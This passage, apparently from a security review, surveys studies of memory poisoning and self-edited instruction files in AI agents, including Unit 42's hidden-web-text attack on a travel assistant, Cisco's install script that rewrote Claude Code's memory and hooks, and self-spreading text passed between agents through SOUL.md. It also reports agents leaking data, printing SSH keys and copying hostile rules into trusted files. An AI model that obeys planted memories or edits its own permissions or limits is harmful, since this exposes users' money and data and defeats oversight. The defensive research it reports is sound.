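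The text in those runs was generic, but Yang and colleagues also had a language model tailor it to each memory system. The model received a description of how the system stores and returns text, tested versions in a separate simulated environment, and received feedback on the stage at which each version failed. The researchers then used the best version in MemoryDojo.

With this tuned text, the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed rose from 15.30% to 46.26% for Letta, from 21.02% to 44.01% for A-MEM, from 20.38% to 29.76% for Memora, and from 7.90% to 21.02% for Mem0. It rose only slightly for Graphiti, from 7.76% to 9.31%.

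Letta's search returned the tuned text only slightly more often than the generic text (72.21% of later tasks, up from 64.88%). Once the text was retrieved, the agent acted on the tuned version much more often, 64.06% of the time compared with 23.59% for the generic version. Retrieval explains most of the difference between systems under a generic attack, but a careful attacker can make an attack much more effective by changing only the wording.

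The effects on Letta were also unusually concentrated in certain runs. The tuned text had some effect in 50.54% of runs and in 46.26% of all later tasks, so in the runs it affected, it seems to have affected nearly every later task. Yang and colleagues show a run in which the text had entered Letta's core block, which the software gives the model in every session. HERMES, which loads a memory snapshot at the start of each session, has the same weakness.

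Agents obeyed generic text more often in the first session than in later ones. With tuned text, they obeyed more often in later sessions, and this held for all five systems. For A-MEM, the agent obeyed tuned text in 19.35% of first sessions and 44.01% of later tasks. A team that watches for strange behavior only while the agent reads an email would miss many of these attacks.

The text can also multiply, because the software saves a record of each session in which the agent acts on a poisoned memory. The new entry makes the attacker's request look like established practice. With A-MEM, 39.72% of searches that returned the hostile text included at least one of these later copies, and tuning raised this to 62.84%. Deleting the original entry is therefore not enough, and a team that finds one also has to look for everything the agent saved after reading it.

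### How a fuller memory changes the odds

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which helps the attacker because nothing competes with the hostile text. Yang and colleagues tested a fuller memory by loading about 50 harmless conversations before the mixed-domain tasks. These figures all use tasks from several domains, so they start lower than the single-domain ones:

| Memory system | Acted on, memory empty at the start | Acted on, after about 50 harmless sessions |
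|---|---:|---:|
| Letta | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Memora | 8.44% | 5.32% |
| A-MEM | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Mem0 | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Graphiti | 2.73% | 1.54% |

Four of the systems still saved the text more than 95% of the time, but their searches returned it less often. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, possibly because older material influenced what went into the core block.

Even if an agent rarely obeys the attacker on any one task, the risk can accumulate over a run. With Memora, the agent obeyed at least once in 45.16% of the runs that began with a full memory. For a payments assistant, once may be enough, because the attacker may need only one transfer.

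The same issue affects the best-known claims about memory poisoning. MINJA is a 2025 attack in which an ordinary user poisons an agent's shared memory just by sending the agent queries. Its inventors reported injection success of over 95% and attack success of over 70% on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) re-examined the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data, which could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

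With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate entries in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. Doubling the number of hostile queries did little to help the attack. But when the agent retrieved ten memories per question instead of three, success rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% on Llama.

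Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way. Their experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, since it used one pair of patients, two small models and a search that compared texts character by character. The hostile entries named a second patient, so they matched an ordinary question less closely and ranked lower. A search by meaning might rank them differently.

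The total size of the memory probably also matters less than the number of entries on the same subject. The accounts-payable assistant may hold thousands of memories but only two or three about a new supplier, so a false account number for that supplier would have few other entries to compete with it for retrieval. MINJA's original figures were measured under conditions that favor the attacker, but 6.67% isn't a safe estimate for other deployments either.

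### The gap between saving and acting

A saved entry can have no effect for weeks. In *Hidden in Memory*, researchers used documents to plant false memories about a user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain address. They then started new sessions, half on related topics and half on unrelated ones.

When the new task was related and involved tools, the memory manager returned the false entry 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Models that received the entry acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. For unrelated tasks, the memory manager returned the entry only 13% to 18% of the time, and models that received it acted on it 6% to 17% of the time. A routine test could easily miss such an entry because the test would have to cover the right subject.

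The full attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tool-using tasks. The 3.0% figure is probably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saved the false memory only 5.5% of the time in this setup but acted on it in 60% of related tasks once it was saved. The researchers also repeated 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 got the memory saved on each site. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, this confirms that real products have the weakness but doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed.

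*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) looks more closely at models that save a bad instruction and then seem to ignore it. In the test, an agent reads a fake compliance memo in the company's document store, saves the memo's rule about forwarding email, and goes through two harmless sessions. In the fourth session, a user asks it to review stored policies and draft a status email. Leong ran this test on 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Seven sent confidential material to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so at least once.

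GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did so in 40 runs each, but this is weak evidence of resistance, because the user had asked only for a draft and these models almost never sent any email. The poisoned rule took effect when the task involved sending something. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, they leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

Leong's tools were simulated, and the document store held only three documents, so the agent was almost certain to find the memo. The rates therefore don't predict what would happen in a company. But the results show that a team can't assume an agent is safe just because a saved instruction had no effect in one kind of task.

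### What has happened outside laboratories

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the whole attack on a travel assistant it had built with Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications. The assistant used Bedrock's memory feature, which has a model summarize each session when it ends and adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

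The victim asks the assistant to read a web page that contains hidden text. The text targets the summarizer, not the conversation, so the assistant answers normally. The summarizer then records the attacker's instructions under an invented topic. Days later, the victim books a trip, and the assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server inside a web address. The victim sees nothing unusual in either session.

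Unit 42 tested this attack with Bedrock's optional Guardrails filter switched off and did not report a success rate. Amazon responded that turning on the filter's prompt-attack policy protects against the attack. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this specific version, and it doesn't consider the attack a flaw in Bedrock.

The best evidence of real-world memory poisoning comes from advertising. On February 10, Microsoft (2026) described companies that put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

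Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the links, so a marketing team can do this without technical skill.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants saved the instruction or how many users got a skewed recommendation, and it says some previously reported behaviors no longer worked. The method is simpler than the one in the laboratory studies because the user's click submits the hostile text as the user's own request.

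The evidence here for serious harms, such as stolen bookings and redirected payments, comes from research demonstrations. Unit 42 attacked an assistant it had built, and MemoryDojo and Leong's tests ran in simulations. But that is not a strong reason to wait before defending against these attacks. Microsoft's cases show that ordinary companies will try to write to strangers' AI memories for a small commercial benefit, and a criminal would have more to gain. Poisoned memories are also easy to overlook, and the victim in Unit 42's demonstration would have had no reason to report anything.

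### Narrow write policies

How much a narrow write policy helps depends on its details. Torres and colleagues built a defense called AM-Sentry with three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, a language model judges whether an entry will be useful later. This is a poor test of safety because hostile text often looks useful. It admitted about 97% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and about 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

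The middle level scores each entry on four properties between 0 and 1: usefulness (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o). It then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

and saves the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V, the vulnerability score, is below 0.6. An instruction has type 1.0, and an untrusted outside sender has origin 0.2, so an outsider's instruction gets V = 0.8 and the policy rejects it.

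But a plain fact has type 0, which makes V zero no matter who sent it. If the judge rates a false bank account as essential information, U is at least 0.6 even with the lowest reliability score, so the policy saves it and would not stop the attack on the accounts-payable assistant.

At the strictest level, a model checks each entry against a seven-point list, which includes whether the entry could redirect messages or change the agent's behavior. A second model then checks the first one's decision. This cut the share of attacks saved to an average of 15% with three of the four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it still let through 77%, so this level needs a capable model as the judge.

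The defense made the agent only slightly less useful. In a simulated work week, the strictest policy and the check on retrieved memories lowered the answer-quality score by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models for an agent using A-MEM. Each saved entry also requires one or two extra model calls. However, Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the defense, and the results in *Hidden in Memory* suggest that such attackers could succeed more often. In that study, the best set of written rules for the agent reduced successful saves on the Kimi K2.6 model from 95.0% to 6.2%, but when the researchers rewrote the attack with the rules in view, it succeeded 64.6% of the time.

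### Provenance labels

A model's assessment of a memory entry is a poor substitute for a record of where the entry came from. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each entry a trust score based largely on a model's assessment and automatic checks of the output. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were attacks.

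Real provenance is more work to maintain. Systems such as A-MEM rewrite and link old notes as new ones arrive, and the software has to preserve the label through each change. If a note combines a clerk's statement with a supplier's, it should get the lower level of trust. The copies that Yang and colleagues found are harder to handle because they come from the agent's own sessions and look like internal records. The software has to mark anything the agent saves after reading a supplier's email as influenced by that email. In an assistant that reads email all day, this label could eventually cover most of the memory and be of little use in later checks.

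Provenance also doesn't help when the attack comes through a trusted source. In Leong's test, the malicious memo was in the company's own document store, so a correct label would have marked it as internal. A criminal can also control a supplier's real email account.

### Separation by user

Giving each user a separate memory blocks attacks like MINJA, where one user poisons entries that another user's session will retrieve. But the staff in the hospital example shared a memory because one person's past queries help the others, and separate memories would remove that benefit.

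Giving each user a separate memory doesn't stop an outsider whose text reaches the victim's own session. Unit 42 isolated each user's memory in its travel assistant, and the attack still worked on the person who opened the page, though the damage couldn't spread to other users. Separating memories by supplier would be more useful for the accounts-payable assistant, because text from one supplier couldn't come up while a clerk was paying another. A supplier, or someone impersonating it, could still lie about that supplier's account.

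### Expiry dates

Expiry limits how long an attacker can wait for planted text to take effect. Bedrock lets developers keep memories for up to 365 days, but a travel assistant probably needs few of them after the trip. In MemoryDojo's mixed trajectories, the hostile text lost influence over time in four of the five systems, even without expiry. The exception was Letta, whose agent still followed the text in around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, so an expiry date would help most there.

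A short limit also deletes things the company wants to keep. A supplier that bills once a year would have to restate its preferences every time. An expiry date based on when an entry was last saved can fail completely, because the agent may save a new copy with a new date each time it acts on the hostile text. The limit should run from the date the original email arrived.

Lowering trust as a memory ages has a similar weakness. In the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues simulated a filter that combined age with the trust score. It would not have removed any of the 54 attacks, because all of them started with a perfect score.

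### Quarantine and user confirmation

Quarantine means storing a new entry where the agent can't use it until a person or program has checked it. Neither Torres and colleagues nor Leong tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A delay alone doesn't stop an attack designed to stay dormant. The check has to compare the entry with something the attacker doesn't control, such as the supplier database or a phone number the company already had on file. Checking takes staff time, and the assistant will seem forgetful in the meantime. Quarantine makes sense for bank details and delivery addresses, but probably not for a supplier's preferred invoice format.

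Asking the user to confirm each memory takes less work and would have exposed Unit 42's attack, where the victim never saw the summary. Microsoft Copilot lets people view and delete saved memories, and Microsoft advises them to look for entries they don't remember creating. That only helps if people check a settings page. A confirmation request at the moment of saving is harder to miss, but people who see many of these requests tend to approve them without reading.

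Asking the user to confirm a memory entry also works only if the user can recognize a false one. A person can easily reject "prefers to send files to this unknown address", but a clerk who sees "Supplier's account ends in 4410" can't tell whether it is correct without looking it up. The confirmation prompt should at least show which email the claim came from.

### Checks when the agent reads its memory

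AM-Sentry also has a model review each retrieved entry before the agent sees it and remove instructions from untrusted senders, unverifiable claims and anything that contradicts trusted information. Combined with the strictest write policy, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to below 12% on average for three models and to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. The review helped most with Llama, where the write policy had let most attacks into memory. It requires another model call whenever the agent uses its memory.

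A team can also have the memory system return less text. In the hospital test, returning three memories per question was much safer than returning ten, and Graphiti's short facts were safer than A-MEM's notes. Returning less also loses some useful material. In the runs with a full memory, agents correctly answered 70.16% of questions about the older conversations with Graphiti and 76.86% with A-MEM.

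Leong tested the most drastic option, removing the tool that reads saved memories. Of six defenses tried on nine open-weight models, it was the only one that worked well, and it stopped the attack completely on eight of the models. Filters on the user's message missed the hostile text because it came from the document store. With security rules written into the prompt, the attack still succeeded 77.8% of the time.

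An agent without that tool can't use most of what it has saved, so few teams would accept this as a permanent setting. It is more practical as an emergency measure while someone cleans up the memory. Even then, three other models that Leong tested found the original memo in the document store and followed it again in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Cleaning up a poisoned memory therefore has to include the document or email it came from.

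## Letting agents edit their own instructions

The software loads an agent's instruction file before the first message of every session. If the agent can also write to that file, one bad edit will reach every later session without the agent having to search for it. A team that distrusts its agent's memory can switch off the tool that reads it, but it can't do the same with the instruction file, because the software loads the file automatically and the agent needs it to do its job.

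Teams let agents edit their own instructions because it saves work. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable assistant to put the purchase order number at the top of every reply. If the assistant adds the request to its instruction file, nobody has to repeat it and no developer has to release a new version. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of gradual adaptation as central to the design of OpenClaw.

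Some setups go much further and encourage self-modification. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in the workspace of a fictional software engineer, where the instructions call self-modification "expected behavior, not extraordinary". The agent should save anything that might be useful later and mention the change afterwards, without asking first. The stated reason is that an unnecessary edit wastes seconds, while the harm from a lost fact grows with every session. However, the instructions also let the agent save preferences the engineer never voiced, and the policy would be sensible only if every fact came from the engineer.

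Letting agents edit their own instructions is convenient, but its effect on the quality of their work is less certain. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness from generic instruction files in three Python code repositories, although one way of supplying the text reduced wasted test runs. The study could have missed a gain of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points, and it covered files like those developers write, not files that agents maintain for themselves.

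### What one write can do

Text in an instruction file is present in every session, like the memory snapshot that HERMES loads, and it appears where the model expects guidance from its owner. The text's authority depends on the product. OpenClaw inserts the file SOUL.md into the system prompt, the part of the context window that developers train models to weight most heavily. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md as project guidance, which Anthropic describes as context rather than enforced configuration, according to *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026). A model may ignore a bad line in either file in one session, but it could still obey that line in any later one.

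In the accounts-payable case, the permission that lets the assistant add a clerk's formatting request to its instructions also lets it add a sentence from a supplier's email, such as "suppliers may confirm new bank details by replying to this address". That sentence would weaken the check for every supplier, while a false memory about one supplier's account puts payments to that supplier at risk. It also looks like a policy the finance team wrote.

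### Instructions, memory and configuration

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, use the term *self-state* for everything an agent stores that influences its later decisions, tool use or knowledge. They define it by function, because the same filename can do different jobs in different products. In their OpenClaw test setup, it covers three targets:

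| Target | Example files | What a bad edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, USER.md | The agent's persona, its working rules and what it assumes about its owner |
| Memory | MEMORY.md and a folder of notes | What the agent takes to be true about past work |
| Configuration | openclaw.json, HEARTBEAT.md | Runtime settings and recurring tasks |

Memory files belong in this section when the software loads them automatically, because little then distinguishes a remembered "fact" from a rule in the model's context.

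Letting an agent edit its configuration is more dangerous in one respect than letting it edit its instructions. A model can recognize a hostile instruction and refuse to follow it, but ordinary software applies a setting without giving the model a chance to object. If the accounts-payable assistant can edit the settings file that contains the amount above which a clerk must approve a payment, it can raise its own limit. Similarly, if a coding agent can edit the file that records which commands its user has chosen to always allow, it can add a command and then run it without the user's approval.

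### The forms an attack can take

Chen and colleagues define a *self-state attack* as a file operation that an attacker induces and the agent carries out with its legitimate permissions. They classify these attacks by target and along three other axes.

- **Mechanism.** The attack can modify existing content, add content, delete it, or deny access by changing the file's permissions.
- **Granularity.** The edit can replace a whole file, change tens to hundreds of bytes, change about a line, or change at most four bytes.
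- **Timing.** The attack can consist of a single edit, or the attacker can place edits in busy periods, in quiet periods, or in many small steps over a long time.

Raising an approval limit from $500 to $5000 takes one extra character. Deleting the line that requires a phone call before any change of bank details leaves no hostile text for a scanner to find. Blocking access to the instruction file can have a similar effect, because some software treats a file it can't read as missing. The assistant would then start work without the finance team's rules.

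The difficulty for a defender is that a hostile edit can look the same as a useful one. For a file R, let A(R) be the operations an attacker might induce and L(R) the legitimate ones. Let π(x) be what a security check observes about an operation x, such as the account that made it, the file, the type of operation and the change in size. The problem arises when

∃ a ∈ A(R), ∃ ℓ ∈ L(R) : π(a) = π(ℓ)

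At least one hostile operation and one legitimate operation produce identical observations, so a check that uses only those observations must allow both or block both. For example, the same program could add either a clerk's formatting preference or a supplier's false policy to the same file, and both edits could be 70 bytes long. Not every attack matches a legitimate operation in this way, and a check that also used the content of the edit or the reason for it might distinguish the two.

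### Cisco's attack on Claude Code

In April 2026, researchers at Cisco described an attack that reached Claude Code's memory and configuration. Claude Code keeps notes for itself in files named MEMORY.md, and the version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt.

The attack starts when a user asks Claude Code to set up a code repository. Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. Packages from npm can run a script during installation, and a script in this repository overwrites the MEMORY.md file of every project on the machine. It also changes the global settings so that a *hook*, a command that runs automatically at a set moment, adds text to the model's context before each of the user's prompts. The script then adds a line to the user's shell configuration that turns on the memory feature whenever the user starts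 Claude Code, even if the user had disabled it.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted false security advice and asked the agent where to store an API key. It recommended putting the key directly in a source file that the developer would share with others, offered to create the necessary files, and gave no warning.

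In Claude Code version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. The fix therefore gave memories less authority but didn't stop scripts from changing them, and Cisco reports no change to hooks or the shell configuration.

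This was a conventional software supply-chain attack in which an ordinary script, not the model, edited the agent's files so that the attack would persist. But it shows why the authority of a file should match the security of whatever can write to it. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, calls the method MemoryTrap in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, and recommends keeping system instructions separate from data that users control.

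Claude Code still loads MEMORY.md, which indexes more detailed notes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that the software deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory folder. A bad note can therefore outlast the transcript that would have shown where it came from.

### Text that copies itself through SOUL.md

A self-edited system prompt can also help hostile text move from one agent to another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, its fellowship program and the Swiss university EPFL, tested this with a chain of agents modeled on OpenClaw. Each agent had an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md that the software inserted into its system prompt. Two agents exchanged messages for a few turns, and then the software wiped their conversation, so only text saved in a file could survive.

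The researchers placed a self-copying text in the first agent's SOUL.md. It contained an action to perform and instructions to persuade the next agent to save the text and pass it on. The actions ranged from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting files from a user's home folder. A language model generated many versions of each text, and the researchers kept and revised the ones that spread best.

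Among the agents that took up these texts, most saved them in SOUL.md. Where an agent saved the text made a large difference in its next conversation:

| Where the agent saved the text | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Carrier failed to spread it | Next agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The 55% and 17% are rates of transmission to the next agent. They don't measure how often an attacker gets text into either kind of file.

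Most of the gap arises before the next agent makes any decision. Agents that had saved the text in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it in the next session and never mentioned it. When a carrier did try to pass the text on, the next agent adopted it in about 71% of cases (55 of 77) if the carrier had saved it in SOUL.md, and in about 55% (17 of 31) otherwise. The self-edited prompt seems to matter mainly because the agent starts each session with the text in view.

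But the agents chose where to save the text, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. An agent that put it in a side file may have been less convinced from the start. If so, the table exaggerates the effect of SOUL.md. A better test would assign the location at random.

The spread also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to cooperate even when the text was already in its own SOUL.md. It removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a coding task spread the text less often, mainly because they lost track of it while working.

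The evolved texts failed to spread on a simulated social network for agents. The researchers had moderate success there with Gemini 3 Flash only after adding an install script that overwrote SOUL.md directly, much as Cisco's script overwrote MEMORY.md. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no evidence of a very successful one. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the threat real but currently limited, which fits these results.

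### Text that is already in the file

In preliminary attempts, Gadgil and colleagues found that hostile outside content rarely caused Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to overwrite its own trusted files. They give no success rate and few details, so the finding supports little more than the claim that simple attacks don't easily work.

The main experiment started with the hostile text already in place, as it would be if a user had copied someone else's instruction file from the internet. One rule required the agent to add code that prints the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. Another required it to install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities, and a third required it to recommend a particular credit card in answer to any finance question. The user then gave the agent a normal task.

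Each cell below shows how often the agent obeyed in a single session, then how often the rule was still in the files after a separate run of three sessions. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Model | Print the private key | Install the outdated package | Recommend the card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
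| GPT-5.2 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 20% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Planted text can therefore be very effective, but it doesn't work consistently. The columns also can't show which type of file is most dangerous, because the researchers put each rule in a different file. The private key rule was in a file that loads automatically, while the other two were in files the agent reads only if it follows a pointer to them.

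Opus 4.7 recognized the credit card rule as a probable injection and ignored it, but it usually asked the user whether to delete the lines instead of deleting them. This caution about editing someone's files is reasonable, but it leaves the rule in place for a later session, which may run on a cheaper model.

Letting agents edit their instructions sometimes improved security. Both OpenAI models often deleted the rule about the private key and wrote a new one against exposing secrets. In another case, editing made things worse. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but while tidying its instructions, it copied the requirement to install it from a low-level preferences file into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. No attacker had asked it to copy the line, and the model failed to identify the line as hostile.

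An agent's own work can also reinforce a rule. In the three-session runs, Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first coding tasks and 100% of second ones. By the second task, a file in the project might already contain the code, which would make it look like the project's normal style.

### When planted guidance has little effect

Subtler guidance may have less effect. Santos de Moura and colleagues planted instruction files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering practice, then gave agents 36 programming tasks in C and C++. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and the open-source agent OpenCode with two other models. For each result, they checked whether an input known to crash the original program still caused a memory error.

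The share of secure results ranged from 8 percentage points lower with the file than without it to 6 points higher, and it was higher in four of the six comparisons. Only 30 of 204 pairs of results differed in security. The version with the file was the secure one in 15 of those 30, as expected by chance. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, so they can't rule out a modest effect.

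A plausible reason for the difference from *Bad Memory* is that installing a named package is one concrete step, while "trust the caller's data" is a general attitude that conflicts with what the model has learned about writing C. For the accounts-payable assistant, a specific false procedure is probably more dangerous than a vague suggestion to be less strict.

The agents' explanations weren't a dependable warning. Claude Code named the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages, and in one case it told the developer that it had left out checks because of the file's instructions. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which developers seldom read. It identified the file as an attack in its reasoning in 18 sessions, but named the file in the final message in only four of them. Recognizing the attack didn't ensure safe code either. In three of the 18 sessions,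 the code was insecure while the version written without the file was secure, and in two the reverse was true.

### How far the findings fit together

*Mind Viruses* and *Bad Memory* mostly measure different steps. The 55% in *Mind Viruses* is the chance that an agent with hostile text in its system prompt will infect another agent. The resistance in *Bad Memory* is at an earlier step, where outside content has to get an agent to change its files. Both studies find that text in a trusted file can influence later sessions.

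*Mind Viruses* and *Bad Memory* do seem to conflict on how easily an agent accepts an edit, since more than half of the conversations with a SOUL.md carrier in *Mind Viruses* ended with another agent saving the text. Differences in setup could explain this. The agents in *Mind Viruses* were mostly idle, had a dedicated tool for rewriting SOUL.md and were talking to a persuasive partner. The coding agents in *Bad Memory* had a task and met the hostile text as outside content. The texts in *Mind Viruses* had also been improved over repeated rounds, while Gadgil and colleagues made only exploratory attempts.

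The choice of model matters too, but it probably can't explain everything, because Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies and was one of the two models the evolved texts were designed for.

A third set of results suggests that the sender matters. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested a live OpenClaw installation with four models and sent it plausible requests to change its identity files, which include SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. The agents accepted 65.4% to 96.2% of these edits, depending on the model. The requests arrived as prompts over Telegram, a messaging app that OpenClaw owners use to talk to their agents. An agent should be more willing to change its rules for someone who appears to be its owner than for a web page, so the high rates don't contradict *Bad Memory*.

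This reconciliation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by changing one factor at a time. A study could run the same model in both OpenClaw and Claude Code, and in each one deliver the same text as a message from the owner, a message from another agent and a web page. Until then, a team shouldn't assume that resistance in one product carries over to another.

### Telling the agent to be careful

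The easiest defense to add is a written rule, but its results vary widely. In *Mind Viruses*, a paragraph in SOUL.md warning about ideas that try to spread themselves stopped transmission completely, even after the researchers evolved new texts to get past it. But a supplier's false policy doesn't try to spread, so the warning wouldn't cover it. Wang, Tu and colleagues added general safety principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this only lowered the success rate of attacks through identity files from 85.4% to 49.2%.

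They also tested a rule about the files themselves, which told the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The test used matched sets of hostile and legitimate requests:

| Model | Hostile edits: no rule | Hostile edits: with rule | Legitimate edits: no rule | Legitimate edits: with rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100.0% | 13.2% |
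| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100.0% | 10.0% |

On average, the rule cut hostile edits from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut legitimate edits to about 6%. The agents mostly stopped making edits and hardly got better at telling good ones from bad ones. Sonnet 4.5 even made a slightly larger share of the hostile edits than of the legitimate ones.

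The drawback may be smaller in practice than in these figures. The agent is supposed to wait for approval, so an owner who answers its requests could still let the useful edits through. Having a person decide might be right for a policy about bank details but would be tiresome for every formatting preference. If the rule is in a file that the agent can edit, an attacker who gets one edit accepted can also have the rule removed.

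### Read-only files

The operating system can enforce a restriction regardless of the model's judgment, but the details are easy to get wrong. Using the agent's own account, Chen and colleagues tried six ways to change or remove a protected MEMORY.md: overwriting it, appending to it, emptying it, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it.

Marking the file as read-only blocked the first three. Making the administrator account the file's owner also stopped the agent from restoring write permission, but the agent could still delete or replace the file, because those actions depend on the folder's permissions. Three stronger Linux controls blocked all six: a flag that makes a file immutable, and the access-control systems AppArmor and Landlock.

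These controls also blocked an approved update by the same account. This is a serious drawback for a notes file that the agent needs to write to every day. It matters much less for standing instructions, which a person can edit from a separate account. The accounts-payable assistant needs only read access to the finance team's rules.

Read-only files also make monitoring more useful. Chen and colleagues tested AIDE, a tool that raises an alarm when a file changes. It detected 52 of 55 attacks but raised an alarm in 32 of 60 normal runs, and in all 32 the agent had legitimately changed its own files. A decision tree that used the size and timing of edits raised only 3 false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 15 of those. If the agent never has a legitimate reason to change a file, a simple change alarm should be accurate enough.

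Configuration that controls permissions or approvals should always get this treatment. A missed preference wastes a little of the user's time, but a setting can't limit an agent that can change it. The protection also has to cover hooks, scheduled tasks and the shell's startup files, because Cisco's attack used more than the memory files to stay in place.

### Proposed changes that a person reviews

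A team can keep most of the adaptation by letting the agent suggest edits without applying them. The agent writes each suggestion to a separate place, and a reviewer reads it as a *diff*, which shows the lines to be added or removed. After the reviewer approves the edit, a different program applies it, running under an account the agent doesn't control. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar "trusted update broker", or a fixed period for updates, but they didn't build or test either one.

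A diff makes some attacks much easier to spot. It shows a deleted rule as a removed line, even though the deletion leaves no hostile text in the file. It also shows a single changed digit, although a tired reviewer could miss it. An attack can also be spread over many small edits, each of which may look harmless, so reviewers should sometimes compare the current file with the last version that someone read in full.

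Reviewers can still approve a bad change that sounds sensible. The instruction files in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues did not contain words such as "security" and "attack" and read like ordinary engineering advice. The package requirement that GPT-5.2 moved into AGENTS.md also looked ordinary to anyone who didn't know the version was unsafe. As with requests to confirm a memory, the proposal should show the email or document that prompted it. A reviewer would judge "Suppliers may confirm bank details by email" very differently after seeing that a supplier suggested it.

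None of these studies measured how well human reviewers perform. Review is probably practical for a one-page instruction file that changes a few times a month, but not for an agent that proposes 20 edits a day.

### Version control and rollback

Version control stores every earlier state of a file, so a team can see when a line appeared and restore the version before it. This helps only if the agent can't change the history too. Chen and colleagues ran attacks that corrupted an agent's files and destroyed any backups they could reach, including those under the agent's own account. Backups under a protected account survived, and the researchers used them to restore the files exactly in all eight attacks they tried. A version history in the agent's own folder is exposed in the same way as the unprotected backups, so the team needs a copy elsewhere that the agent can't rewrite.

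Restoring a file also removes any good edits made since that version. The median session in Chen and colleagues' normal runs changed one file of this kind, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files depending on the type of work. Rolling back one session therefore loses little, but the loss can grow if nobody notices the attack for a month. The team also has to identify the last clean version, which the researchers assumed was already known in their experiments.

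Restoring a single file may not end the attack. In Cisco's case, the hook would still add hostile text after someone restored MEMORY.md. If agents exchange messages, a cleaned agent can pick up the text again from another, so Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that a team may have to reset most of the infected agents at once.

### Keeping preferences apart from rules

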